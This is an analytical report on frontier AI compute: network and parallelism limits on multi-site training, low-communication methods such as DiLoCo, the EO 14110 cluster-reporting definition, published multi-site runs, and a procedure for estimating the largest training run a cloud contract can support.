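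A developer that builds its own data center can also be delayed by rain, but it can hire another contractor or move chips to a site that is ready. A tenant has to rely on its supplier to do either.

Owners can also plan further ahead than tenants. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (March 2026) reported that the two companies dropped a planned expansion at Abilene after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the expansion site from Crusoe. OpenAI's rights to the existing buildings did not cover the land next door, so a competitor could have taken the space OpenAI would have needed for a larger cluster.

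## When contracted capacity can work as one training cluster

The land beside OpenAI's buildings at Abilene was valuable because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly. A developer that rents 20,000 chips in each of five states may therefore be unable to train a model that it could train on 100,000 chips in one data center.

Accelerators are contiguous if they are close enough and well enough connected to train one model together. How close they must be depends on how the developer divides the work.

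### Four layers of network

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the networks within and between its Fairwater data centers, which the company designed to train very large models. In each rack, Nvidia's NVLink connects up to 72 Blackwell GPUs at 1.8 terabytes (14,400 gigabits) a second. Ethernet connects the racks at 800 gigabits a second per GPU. NVLink is therefore 18 times as fast, or nine times if the 1.8 terabytes counts traffic in both directions. A separate fiber-optic network connects the sites.

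| Layer | Typical size | Connection | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed group | One rack, such as 72 GPUs | Short-range links such as NVLink | Splitting single calculations between chips |
| Building | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Ethernet or a similar network | Splitting a model by layers, or the data between copies of the model |
| Campus | Several buildings within a few kilometers | The same network, extended between buildings | The same, if the links between buildings are fast enough |
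| Linked sites | Campuses up to thousands of kilometers apart | Long-distance fiber | Splitting the data between copies of the model |

Developers can't avoid these networks by using fewer chips for longer, because training runs have a practical time limit. They have scaled up training mostly by adding chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the original Transformer of 2017 trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. All else being equal, each added GPU increases the data that the chips must exchange per second.

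### Three ways to divide the work

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate gradients, which show how to adjust each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The chips then update the parameters and start the next batch.

Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations between chips, which have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber. If a model has 100 layers and its chips combine results four times per layer, chips that far apart would wait at least two seconds for every small portion of the batch. Inside a rack, each exchange takes millionths of a second, so the wait is negligible. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips joined by high-speed links.

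Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers. A group passes its results to the next group and starts on more data. The groups communicate less often than under tensor parallelism, so they can be in different racks or buildings.

Data parallelism gives each group a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups exchange gradients once per step so that every copy receives the same update. A large run usually combines all three methods.

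Researchers disagree about which method is best for distant sites. *CrossPipe* (2025) found pipeline parallelism the most feasible, whereas Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses data parallelism in its example of a very large run. The two methods can send similar amounts of data between sites. The largest batch DeepSeek used for V3 was 63 million tokens (pieces of text). With a batch that size and 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a pipeline split between two sites would send about 1.3 terabytes each way per step. Data parallelism would send 2 terabytes each way for a trillion-parameter model. But sites using data parallelism can synchronize less often, while a pipeline has to pass on its results for every batch.

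### Two sites training a trillion-parameter model

Suppose two sites train a one-trillion-parameter model together by data parallelism and complete a step every ten seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each site must send 2 terabytes (16 terabits) of gradients to the other at every step. If they can send throughout the ten seconds, they need 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in each direction.

That is a minimum, because the last gradients aren't ready until the end of the step. If the sites finished calculating before sending anything, and the developer wanted the run to take at most 5% longer, the sites would have half a second per step to send the gradients and would need 32 Tbit/s. Real runs need a bandwidth between these two figures, since chips can send the gradients for some layers while still calculating others.

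The table shows how long 2 terabytes take to arrive, counting only the speed of the link and the delay in the fiber.

| Link speed | Sites 10 km apart | Sites 1,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160.00005 seconds | 160.005 seconds |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | 10.00005 seconds | 10.005 seconds |
| 32 Tbit/s | 0.50005 seconds | 0.505 seconds |

For data parallelism, bandwidth becomes a problem long before distance does, because moving the sites 990 km farther apart adds about 5 milliseconds, while a link that is too slow adds minutes. Distance matters mainly because it raises the cost of the fiber.

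Fiber is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimates that burying it costs about $53,000 per kilometer, so a 1,000 km route would cost $53 million, or about 0.5% of the price of two $5 billion clusters. One pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each. The two sites would need two of those channels for a total of 1.6 Tbit/s, or forty for 32 Tbit/s.

Epoch AI also modeled a much larger case, in which a 72-trillion-parameter model is trained with 10 GW of power at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber. Each pair of neighboring sites would need 6,000 Tbit/s of bandwidth. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of data center construction costs, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because linked sites require permits in several places, are harder to engineer and have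 more ways to fail.

A renter may find the fiber harder to get than these prices suggest. If one cloud company owns both sites, it can sell the connection with the computers, but if two competitors own them, the developer has to arrange the link and persuade both to connect to it. Data charges can also be high. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of training across continents in which transfer fees could exceed the cost of the machines. At a hypothetical two cents per gigabyte, exchanging gradients at every step of a 90-day run would cost $62 million, about 5% of the $1.3 billion rent for two illustrative clusters.

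### Synchronizing less often

The sites can reduce this traffic by letting their copies of the model differ between synchronizations. In a method called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each site trains its own copy for a set number of steps. The sites then average their changes and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue. If the two sites synchronize every 100 steps, they send 2 terabytes every 1,000 seconds, and average traffic falls from 1.6 Tbit/s to 16 Gbit/s.

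A 16 Gbit/s link is enough only if the sites keep training while they send. If they stop, each exchange adds 1,000 seconds and the run takes twice as long. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) notes that basic DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. With 100 fragments, the two sites could send 20 gigabytes during each ten-second step, which fits a 16 Gbit/s link exactly.

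*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the link speeds that real models would need. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needed 687 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Synchronizing every 100 steps lowered this to 72 Gbit/s. The required speed fell less than tenfold although the traffic fell a hundredfold, probably because the sites still paused for each exchange.

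Less frequent synchronization can make the model worse, because each site trains longer without the other sites' updates. Charles and colleagues measured this effect with synchronization every 30 steps. The table compares the model's prediction error (its loss) with that of a model trained using ordinary data parallelism.

| Model size | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
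| 550 million parameters | 0.2% higher | 0.7% higher | 1.7% higher |
| 2.4 billion | 0.1% lower | 0.3% higher | 1.1% higher |
| 10 billion | 0.19% lower | 0.29% higher | Not reported |

Reducing loss by even these small percentages takes a lot of computing. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, a loss 0.29% higher is equivalent to training with about 6% less computing, and a loss 1.1% higher to about 20% less. The penalty shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of copies, so a large run at two sites is a favorable case.

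Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is less optimistic. In the paper's model, the percentage of effective computing lost to infrequent synchronization grows with the logarithm of the interval between synchronizations. The loss is about 10% for a 250-billion-parameter model that synchronizes every 100 steps. On two illustrative clusters of 100,000 accelerators each, that would waste about $130 million of a 90-day run's rent. But the developer would still have the equivalent of 180,000 accelerators working on one model, far more than either site has alone.

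Palanciyan and colleagues got a much worse result with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Their run across three supercomputers reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training at one site. (Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better.) The gap between the two runs is about 6% in loss. Their settings probably explain part of it, since raising the learning rate alone improved the single-site result to 24.5. The test by Charles and colleagues is fairer because they adjusted the settings for each method before comparing them.

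A trillion-parameter model is a hundred times the size of the largest model in Charles and colleagues' comparison. The trend with model size is encouraging, but a developer that relies on it risks hundreds of millions of dollars if the trend doesn't hold at that scale.

A failure at one linked site can also hold up the others. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), every site in basic DiLoCo must wait for the slowest link during an exchange, and one broken link can abort the exchange. An hour's stoppage at two illustrative clusters wastes $600,000 in rent. Douillard and colleagues' system lets the other sites continue when one drops out and brings that site up to date when it returns. In their simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single group that could shrink when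 chips failed.

### A legal definition of a cluster

The US government once wrote a definition of contiguity into policy. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the White House's *EO 14110*, an executive order that required companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, a cluster was reportable if it met three tests:

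- its machines were in a single data center
- networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines
- it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI

The order did not specify the precision of the operations. At 8-bit precision, reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 50,000 H100s or 20,000 Blackwell GPUs. At 16-bit precision, it takes twice as many. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

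Suppose a developer had split one training run between two campuses, each with 18,000 Blackwell GPUs, and linked them at 1.6 Tbit/s. Together the campuses could have performed 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second, but the developer would not have had to report either one as a cluster, because each was below the reporting threshold and they were not in a single data center. Two halls in one building, however, counted as connected if they shared a link slightly faster than 100 Gbit/s, even though exchanging the gradients of a trillion-parameter model over that link would take almost three minutes.

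With 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at each campus, the developer would have had to report both clusters. The government would have known each cluster's location and size, but they counted as separate machines under the definition.

The government would probably still have learned of the run itself, because the order also required developers to report training any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. Even at 30% of their rated speed, the two smaller campuses would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

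The loophole was larger for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report these customers' training runs. By default, the rules covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained on a cluster meeting the same three tests, so a foreign developer's run at the two smaller campuses would have been exempt.

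Rahman considers a more extreme case, in which a developer hides a training run by spreading it across small groups of chips linked by ordinary internet connections. Training with 10²⁶ operations this way would take 4,706 groups of 16 H100s and $3.8 billion of hardware. The model would be only about as good as one trained centrally with a fifth as many operations. Rahman recommends that governments also register clusters by the amount of memory in their accelerators, because a large model is hard to fit on a small group of chips.

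### What the large sites are built to do

Operators publish more about what they designed their networks to do than about the runs they have completed.

Crusoe (2025), which developed the Abilene campus, said it had designed each of the eight buildings for up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" on one network. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, and by Epoch AI's figures 50,000 of them would need almost 10 GW. So Crusoe almost certainly meant 50,000 GB200 units, or 100,000 GPUs, per building.

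Crusoe later said that a single network would link the whole completed campus, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. Oracle calls the design Zettascale10 and keeps each campus within a two-kilometer radius, so a signal can cross it in about 20 microseconds at most. Peter Hoeschele, an OpenAI vice president, told DataCenterNews that the companies deployed the network first at Abilene. Oracle's initial target was clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs, which matches eight buildings of 100,000 GPUs each, although the site's power supply suggests a smaller number.

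Epoch AI judged from satellite images and company statements that the first building was fully operational by late September 2025. Oracle has since said that OpenAI trained a model at the site. The training run could have used one building or several, so it shows only that at least part of the campus works as a training cluster.

Microsoft says each Fairwater site runs as a single cluster and that the design can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It built the data centers with two stories to shorten the cables. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says a dedicated fiber network links the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, roughly 1,000 km apart, so that they can work on the same training job. Microsoft added about 120,000 miles of fiber in a year for this network.

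These documents describe a design and its intended use, but they don't name any model trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said of the need to train in several regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet." A developer that rents capacity at both Fairwater sites could plausibly train one model across them, but Microsoft would have to reserve enough of the link as well as the GPUs.

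Amazon's Project Rainier is built from UltraServers, each of which joins 64 Trainium2 chips through Amazon's high-speed NeuronLink connections. A second network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects UltraServers within and between buildings. Amazon said in October 2025 that Rainier had almost 500,000 Trainium2 chips, enough for about 7,800 UltraServers. That total is an upper limit on the size of a Rainier training run in 2025, because the chips were spread across several data centers and Anthropic also used them for inference.

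In 2024 SemiAnalysis identified two regions where Google had several large AI data centers near one another, one in Ohio and the other spanning Iowa and Nebraska. In the Iowa and Nebraska region, three sites were about 15 miles apart and a fourth was about 50 miles away. Google was connecting the sites with high-bandwidth fiber. Over these distances the fiber delay is less than half a millisecond, so the sites could work much like one campus if the links had enough bandwidth.

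### Runs across several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training "distributed" when one coordinator runs it across several distant sites, and "decentralised" when the parties involved have no coordinator. Frontier developers do distributed training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to assemble enough computers this decade.

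The table lists runs that have taken place.

| Run | Parameters | Sites and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first Gemini model | Not disclosed | Several data centers, distance unknown |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Not disclosed | Several data centers, distance unknown |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Not disclosed | Several buildings, probably close together |
| Nvidia's test in May 2025 | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 km apart |
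| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Many computers connected over the internet |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Four US regions |
| Palanciyan and colleagues' test | 0.6 billion | Three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart |

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports on the first Gemini run. OpenAI described GPT-4.5's training when it released the model in February 2025. Epoch AI reports that Google used data parallelism to split Gemini 2.5's training across buildings, and infers from the likely number of chips that the buildings were close together.

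Developers trained the frontier models in this table across distances that are unknown or probably short, while the runs known to have covered long distances produced smaller models. Nvidia's test comes closest to combining a large model with a long distance. Together, these runs are good evidence that a developer can train a frontier model across several buildings, and weaker evidence that it can do so across sites in different states.

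*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions that exchanged data at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centers can often provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. A trillion-parameter model is 83 times larger, so synchronizing it as often would take about 170 to 420 Gbit/s. The actual requirement would probably be lower, because steps usually take longer for larger models.

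Compression could reduce the traffic further. Rahman reports that the Covenant-72B training run compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality and spent 94.5% of its time computing. With the same compression, the two sites in the trillion-parameter example could synchronize at every step over an 11 Gbit/s link. However, Covenant-72B synchronized infrequently, so the same compression may not work as well for gradients exchanged at every step.

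### Mixing chip types

Anthropic and OpenAI both have contracts for several types of chip. A total in H100-equivalents is a poor guide to the largest model that those chips could pretrain together. (Pretraining is the first and usually most communication-heavy phase of training.)

The first obstacle is that the high-speed connections, NVLink, NeuronLink and Google's links between TPUs, join only compatible chips, so a developer can't split a single calculation between a TPU and a Trainium. The developer has to give each type of chip its own copy of the model, or at least its own layers, and connect the groups over a slower network. The chips also tend to be in different suppliers' data centers, which adds the problem of linking distant sites.

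The developer then needs versions of the training software that give nearly the same results on every type of chip. Different chips need different kernels and can round numbers differently. The small differences that result may average out, but they make it harder for engineers to find the cause when a run goes wrong.

Unequal chip speeds also waste capacity. Suppose a developer combines 100,000 fast chips with 100,000 that are half as fast and gives both groups the same amount of work. The fast chips sit idle half the time, so the combined cluster does no more than the fast chips could do alone. If the developer instead gives the fast chips twice as much work as the slow ones, the cluster does 50% more.

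Palanciyan and colleagues encountered this problem when they combined Nvidia H100s in the Netherlands with AMD MI250X chips in Finland. When the two sites had equal shares of the work, the faster one was idle for 75% of each training period. Giving it more work cut this to 8%. They also added AMD chips at the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, but both AMD sites dropped out before the end, and the Nvidia site finished the run alone.

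Douillard and colleagues at Google mixed two types of TPU in a test with a 2-billion-parameter model. When every group of chips waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Letting each group continue independently raised this to 100%, but the model's scores on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The team recovered nearly all of the lost score by having the coordinating computer wait briefly for more groups to report before each update, while the groups kept training.

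So pretraining on a mix of chip types is possible, at least for small models. But the chips in Google's test shared a designer and software, Palanciyan and colleagues' model was tiny, and neither test included Trainium. A developer with enough chips of one type has little reason to take on the extra work of mixing them with others. It can pretrain on its largest single-type cluster and use the other clusters for inference, experiments or reinforcement learning.

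### Why reinforcement learning tolerates separation

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts many tasks, such as math problems, and a scoring system rates the attempts. The developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, and it can take more than 90% of the training time, according to *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a system that the Chinese technology company ByteDance uses.

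Each group of chips that generates attempts holds a full copy of the model and works at its own pace. It needs fast connections between its own chips but not to other groups. The tasks it receives and the text it sends back are small. The only large transfer is the updated model, which Ye and colleagues say typically goes out every few minutes to every few tens of minutes.

For a trillion-parameter model, sending 2 terabytes every ten minutes takes an average of 27 Gbit/s in one direction. Pretraining the same model with an exchange at every ten-second step takes 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction, about sixty times as much.

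The transfer can still leave chips idle, because a group can't generate attempts with a partly updated model. At 400 Gbit/s, one copy takes 40 seconds, or about 7% of a ten-minute cycle. If 100 groups at a distant site each fetched a copy over that link, the transfers would take more than an hour. ByteDance's system avoids sending the same data repeatedly over the slow link, and groups that already have the new model send it to nearby groups. This cut the time that chips at distant sites spent waiting by a factor of up to 19.

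Different chip types are also less of a problem. A developer could update the model on TPUs and generate attempts on Nvidia GPUs if it had inference software for both, which Anthropic already needs to serve customers. The two chip types may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which can make training less stable, so the developer has to check for these differences or correct them.

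If generating attempts takes 90% of the computing, a developer with 100,000 equally fast accelerators needs only about 10,000 of them in one tightly connected cluster. The rest can be in other states or under short contracts. ByteDance generates some attempts on spare GPUs that it may have to give up at any moment, and losing one interrupts only the group it belongs to.

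## From a contract's headline value to the largest run it can support

Most of the money in a large computing contract pays for machines that no single training run can use, because they arrive too late, sit at another site or are busy serving customers. Subtracting the cost of each of these groups from the contract's headline value gives the cost of the largest run the contract can support.

### The procedure

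1. Divide the contract's total value by its term to get the annual payment.
2. Keep the capacity that the supplier will have delivered when the run starts.
3. Of that, keep one family of chips that the developer's software can train on.
4. Keep the largest group of those chips that can train together.
5. Subtract the capacity that the developer needs for its customers.
6. Multiply by the length of the run as a fraction of a year.

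If gigawatts (GW) measure the capacity, the procedure comes down to one formula:

Cost of run = (total value ÷ years ÷ contracted GW) × usable GW × (days ÷ 365)

A published payment schedule is a better guide to yearly spending than an average. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, spread evenly over the nineteen years to 2045, would be about $47 billion a year, but EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the first twelve months. In single contracts, the early payments are often below the average. Sean points out that Anthropic pays its three big cloud suppliers only as they hand over capacity, so the early payments are small. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one table in the amended prospectus shows payments rising from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that haven't begun.

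Steps 2 to 4 use a list of sites rather than percentages. Suppose half of a 4 GW contract arrives before the run starts, and half of the contract's total capacity is TPUs. Multiplying these percentages gives 1 GW of usable TPUs, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 2 GW, depending on when the TPUs arrive.

The developer decides how much capacity to set aside for customers, so the procedure takes that amount as an input. A company-wide average is a poor substitute because the share can vary between sites. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 capacity for inference, but it could have freed one site for training by moving that site's customers to another.

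### A run at the Oracle contract's price

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, or $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year (the use of one gigawatt of computers for a year). Suppose that when a 90-day run starts, Oracle has delivered two sites, each the size of the 1.2 GW Abilene campus.

| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the term | Five equal years | $60 billion a year for 4.5 GW |
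| Keep what is delivered | Two sites | $32 billion a year for 2.4 GW |
| Keep one chip family | Both sites use the same Nvidia chips | $32 billion a year for 2.4 GW |
| Keep what can train together | One whole site | $16 billion a year for 1.2 GW |
| Subtract capacity for customers | None at this site | $16 billion a year for 1.2 GW |
| Multiply by the length of the run | 90 days | $3.9 billion |

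The run costs about $4 billion at this rental price, or 1.3% of the headline value.

Market rents provide a check on the average price. 1.2 GW can power about 570,000 Blackwell GPUs at 2.1 kilowatts each. Over 90 days they provide 1.23 billion chip-hours, so the run costs $3.20 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey, which Epoch AI uses in its models, put long-term rents at $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. OpenAI and Oracle made their agreement that summer, so the average price is believable.

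The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Original assumption | Alternative | Cost of run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | None | $3.9 billion | 1.23 billion |
| Payments last five years | They last from January 2027 to September 2030 | $5.3 billion | 1.23 billion |
| All 4.5 GW is ready on the first day | Capacity grows evenly over the first two years | $4.9 billion | 1.23 billion |
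| Both power figures count only computers | The site's 1.2 GW also includes cooling and other equipment | $3.0 billion | 0.95 billion |
| The whole site is one cluster | Only half of it can train together | $2.0 billion | 0.62 billion |
| No customers use the site | They use 30% of it | $2.8 billion | 0.86 billion |
| The run lasts 90 days | It lasts 60 days | $2.6 billion | 0.82 billion |

The dates are uncertain because the public descriptions don't match. In a joint statement with SoftBank in September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle said their partnership would exceed $300 billion "over the next five years," or until September 2030. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $300B to Oracle in Risky Cloud Pact* reports that the agreement starts in 2027. If both are right, OpenAI pays the money in less than four years, at $17.8 billion per gigawatt-year.

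Oracle will deliver the capacity gradually, but the market check limits how slow the ramp-up can be. If capacity grew evenly over the five years, the average would be only 2.25 GW and the price would be $6.40 per chip-hour, about twice the long-term rent in the survey. Newer, more expensive chips at the later sites could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The joint statement also describes the capacity as "up to" 4.5 GW. If Oracle delivered 4 GW and OpenAI still paid the full $300 billion, the run would cost $4.4 billion. If the payment fell in proportion to the capacity, the run would cost the same as it would at 4.5 GW.

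The table assumes that a site draws 1.3 watts for every watt its computers use. Epoch AI considers ratios from 1.1 to 1.7 in case OpenAI's disclosed power figures cover whole buildings. The ratio cancels out if the contract and the site define power the same way.

An error about the contract's dates changes the run's estimated cost but not its size, so a run counted at $5.3 billion trains the same model as one counted at $3.9 billion. An error about the network or the customers changes the estimated size, but the developer still owes $16 billion a year for the site. If half of the chips can't join the run and have no other work, the run's true cost is still $3.9 billion, for half the chip-hours.

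The price per megawatt at Abilene may also be different. At 22V Research's estimate for newer Nvidia systems, $16 million per megawatt a year, the run would cost $4.7 billion.

### Matching the payment to the machines

A price per chip-hour is wrong if the payment and the chip count cover different machines. This mistake was easy to make with Anthropic's contract in Memphis. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 alone. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month, which also pays for part of Colossus 2.

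Dividing that payment by 220,000 GPUs and 730 hours gives $7.78 per GPU-hour. This rate is too high because the contract covers 325,000 GPUs, and dividing by all of them gives $5.27. For the illustrative run of 216 million chip-hours, the error raises the estimated cost from $1.14 billion to $1.68 billion.

The $5.27 figure is an average of very different chips. Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, assumes that Colossus 1 has 200,000 older Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 30,000 GB200s, so Anthropic would have about 95,000 newer GPUs at Colossus 2. If the Hopper GPUs cost $2.35 an hour, the March price for a one-year H100 contract, the 125,000 newer GPUs must average about $9.94 an hour.

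That makes the price in Google's contract with SpaceX less surprising. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $11.46 per GPU-hour. This is more than twice Anthropic's average, but Google's GPUs are probably all Blackwells, and its price is only 15% above the Blackwell rate of $9.94. Robonomics found that CoreWeave's list price for a GB200 was $10.50 per GPU-hour.

The payment and the GPU count also have to come from the same date. Anthropic's payment rises to about $3.1 billion a month under the October terms, and dividing that by June's 325,000 GPUs gives $13 per GPU-hour. That overstates the price, because Anthropic rents more GPUs now. The filing doesn't say how many, so nobody outside the two companies can calculate the new price.

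Construction spending can also be mistaken for rent. The joint statement with SoftBank put Stargate at nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. That money buys buildings and chips that will still be working after the three years end, so it isn't three years' rent. Dividing it by 7 GW and three years still gives a plausible-looking rent of about $19 billion per gigawatt-year, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

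### How Epoch AI assigns chips to developers

Contracts show what a developer has promised to pay, and much of that money is for future machines. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer estimates the capacity that five large developers could each already use. It counts rented chips toward the developer that rents them. For a developer inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, it counts only the developer's share of the parent's chips and excludes those the parent rents to others.

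These are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI is its name for xAI.

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | A competitor's estimate of its electrical capacity |
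| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Known capacity of its data centers |

Epoch AI gets each range by running its model many times, as it does for its ownership figures, and here leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results. Some of the inputs are guesses, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

The OpenAI estimate starts with the company's own figure of 1.9 GW. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips each year in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation. It then divides the power among the chips and converts them to H100-equivalents.

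Epoch AI made a separate estimate from typical rents and OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. The result, 1.64 million, is only 6% lower than the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main input, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. Raising Amazon's Trainium2 from 20% to 80% of Anthropic's power lowers the estimate by only 15%. It is harder to explain why Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI at the end of 2025 when it reportedly spent 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

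For Google DeepMind and Meta, the number of chips is fairly well known, but how each company divides them isn't. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's working chips in total. The plausible range is 32% to 67%, so DeepMind could have had more capacity than OpenAI or much less.

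The launch article gives a figure of 615,000 for SpaceXAI, while the documentation gives 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000. The difference is probably due to the second group of chips at Colossus 2. The documentation's model includes a one-in-three chance that some of them were already running at the end of 2025.

#### Models on a partner's cloud

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through services that Microsoft, Amazon and Google run. These services bring in revenue for the cloud company and usually for the developer, but the developer may not be able to move the chips they use to research.

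Epoch AI's estimate follows each developer's accounts. Anthropic pays for the chips and records all of the revenue, so the estimate includes those chips. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used and recorded only 20% of the revenue, so the estimate probably leaves those chips out. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

The choice affects the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, partner services used about 10% of Anthropic's capacity in 2025. In its May newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that including Microsoft's chips would add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's total, though it considers whether to include them debatable.

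| Treatment of partner services | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own accounts | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 |
| Leave them out for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 |
| Include them for both | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 |

For a training run, it makes sense to leave them out for both developers. You and Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI's most important number* that recording the full price of cloud sales inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, so compute per dollar of revenue isn't comparable either.

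#### From a fleet to one run

The estimates cover a developer's whole fleet, so steps 3 to 5 of the procedure still apply. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents included Trainium2 chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The largest known site was the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips provided 470,000 H100-equivalents. That is 40% of the fleet. If all the campus's buildings could work on the same run and no customers used the site, a 90-day run would have had about 1 billion H100-equivalent hours.

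An owner's usable capacity can change quickly, as it has at SpaceX. Epoch AI put SpaceX's Memphis fleet at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and subtracted Colossus 1, leaving 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. If Anthropic's 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 are GB200s, subtracting them too leaves about 0.9 million. Google's contract, which reached its full size in October, takes another 0.3 million. SpaceX is also adding chips, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million by early 2027.

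### Bills, capex or chips

Analysts who want one figure for a developer's computing can count the developer's bill, the cluster owner's capital spending, or the chips the developer can use. There is a good argument for each.

A developer's computing bill includes rented machines that never appear in its capex, and auditors check the bill once the company is public. The bill is sometimes also split between research and serving customers, which chip counts rarely are. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

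Bills are a poor measure of computing because developers pay very different prices. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPUs cost it less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour, because Google pays no cloud company's profit, while renters commonly paid $2 or more for an H100 in 2026. A dollar therefore buys at least twice as much computing at DeepMind as it does for those renters. Prices also change over time, so the growth of Anthropic's bill in 2026 overstates how much computing it gained.

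Capex is the best measure for the whole industry, because adding up owners' spending counts most chips only once. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) also avoids double counting by assigning GPUs to the company that owns or operates them, not to tenants. Capex also limits how fast developers can grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and their capacity grew a third faster than the world's, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, owners' purchases would largely limit their growth.

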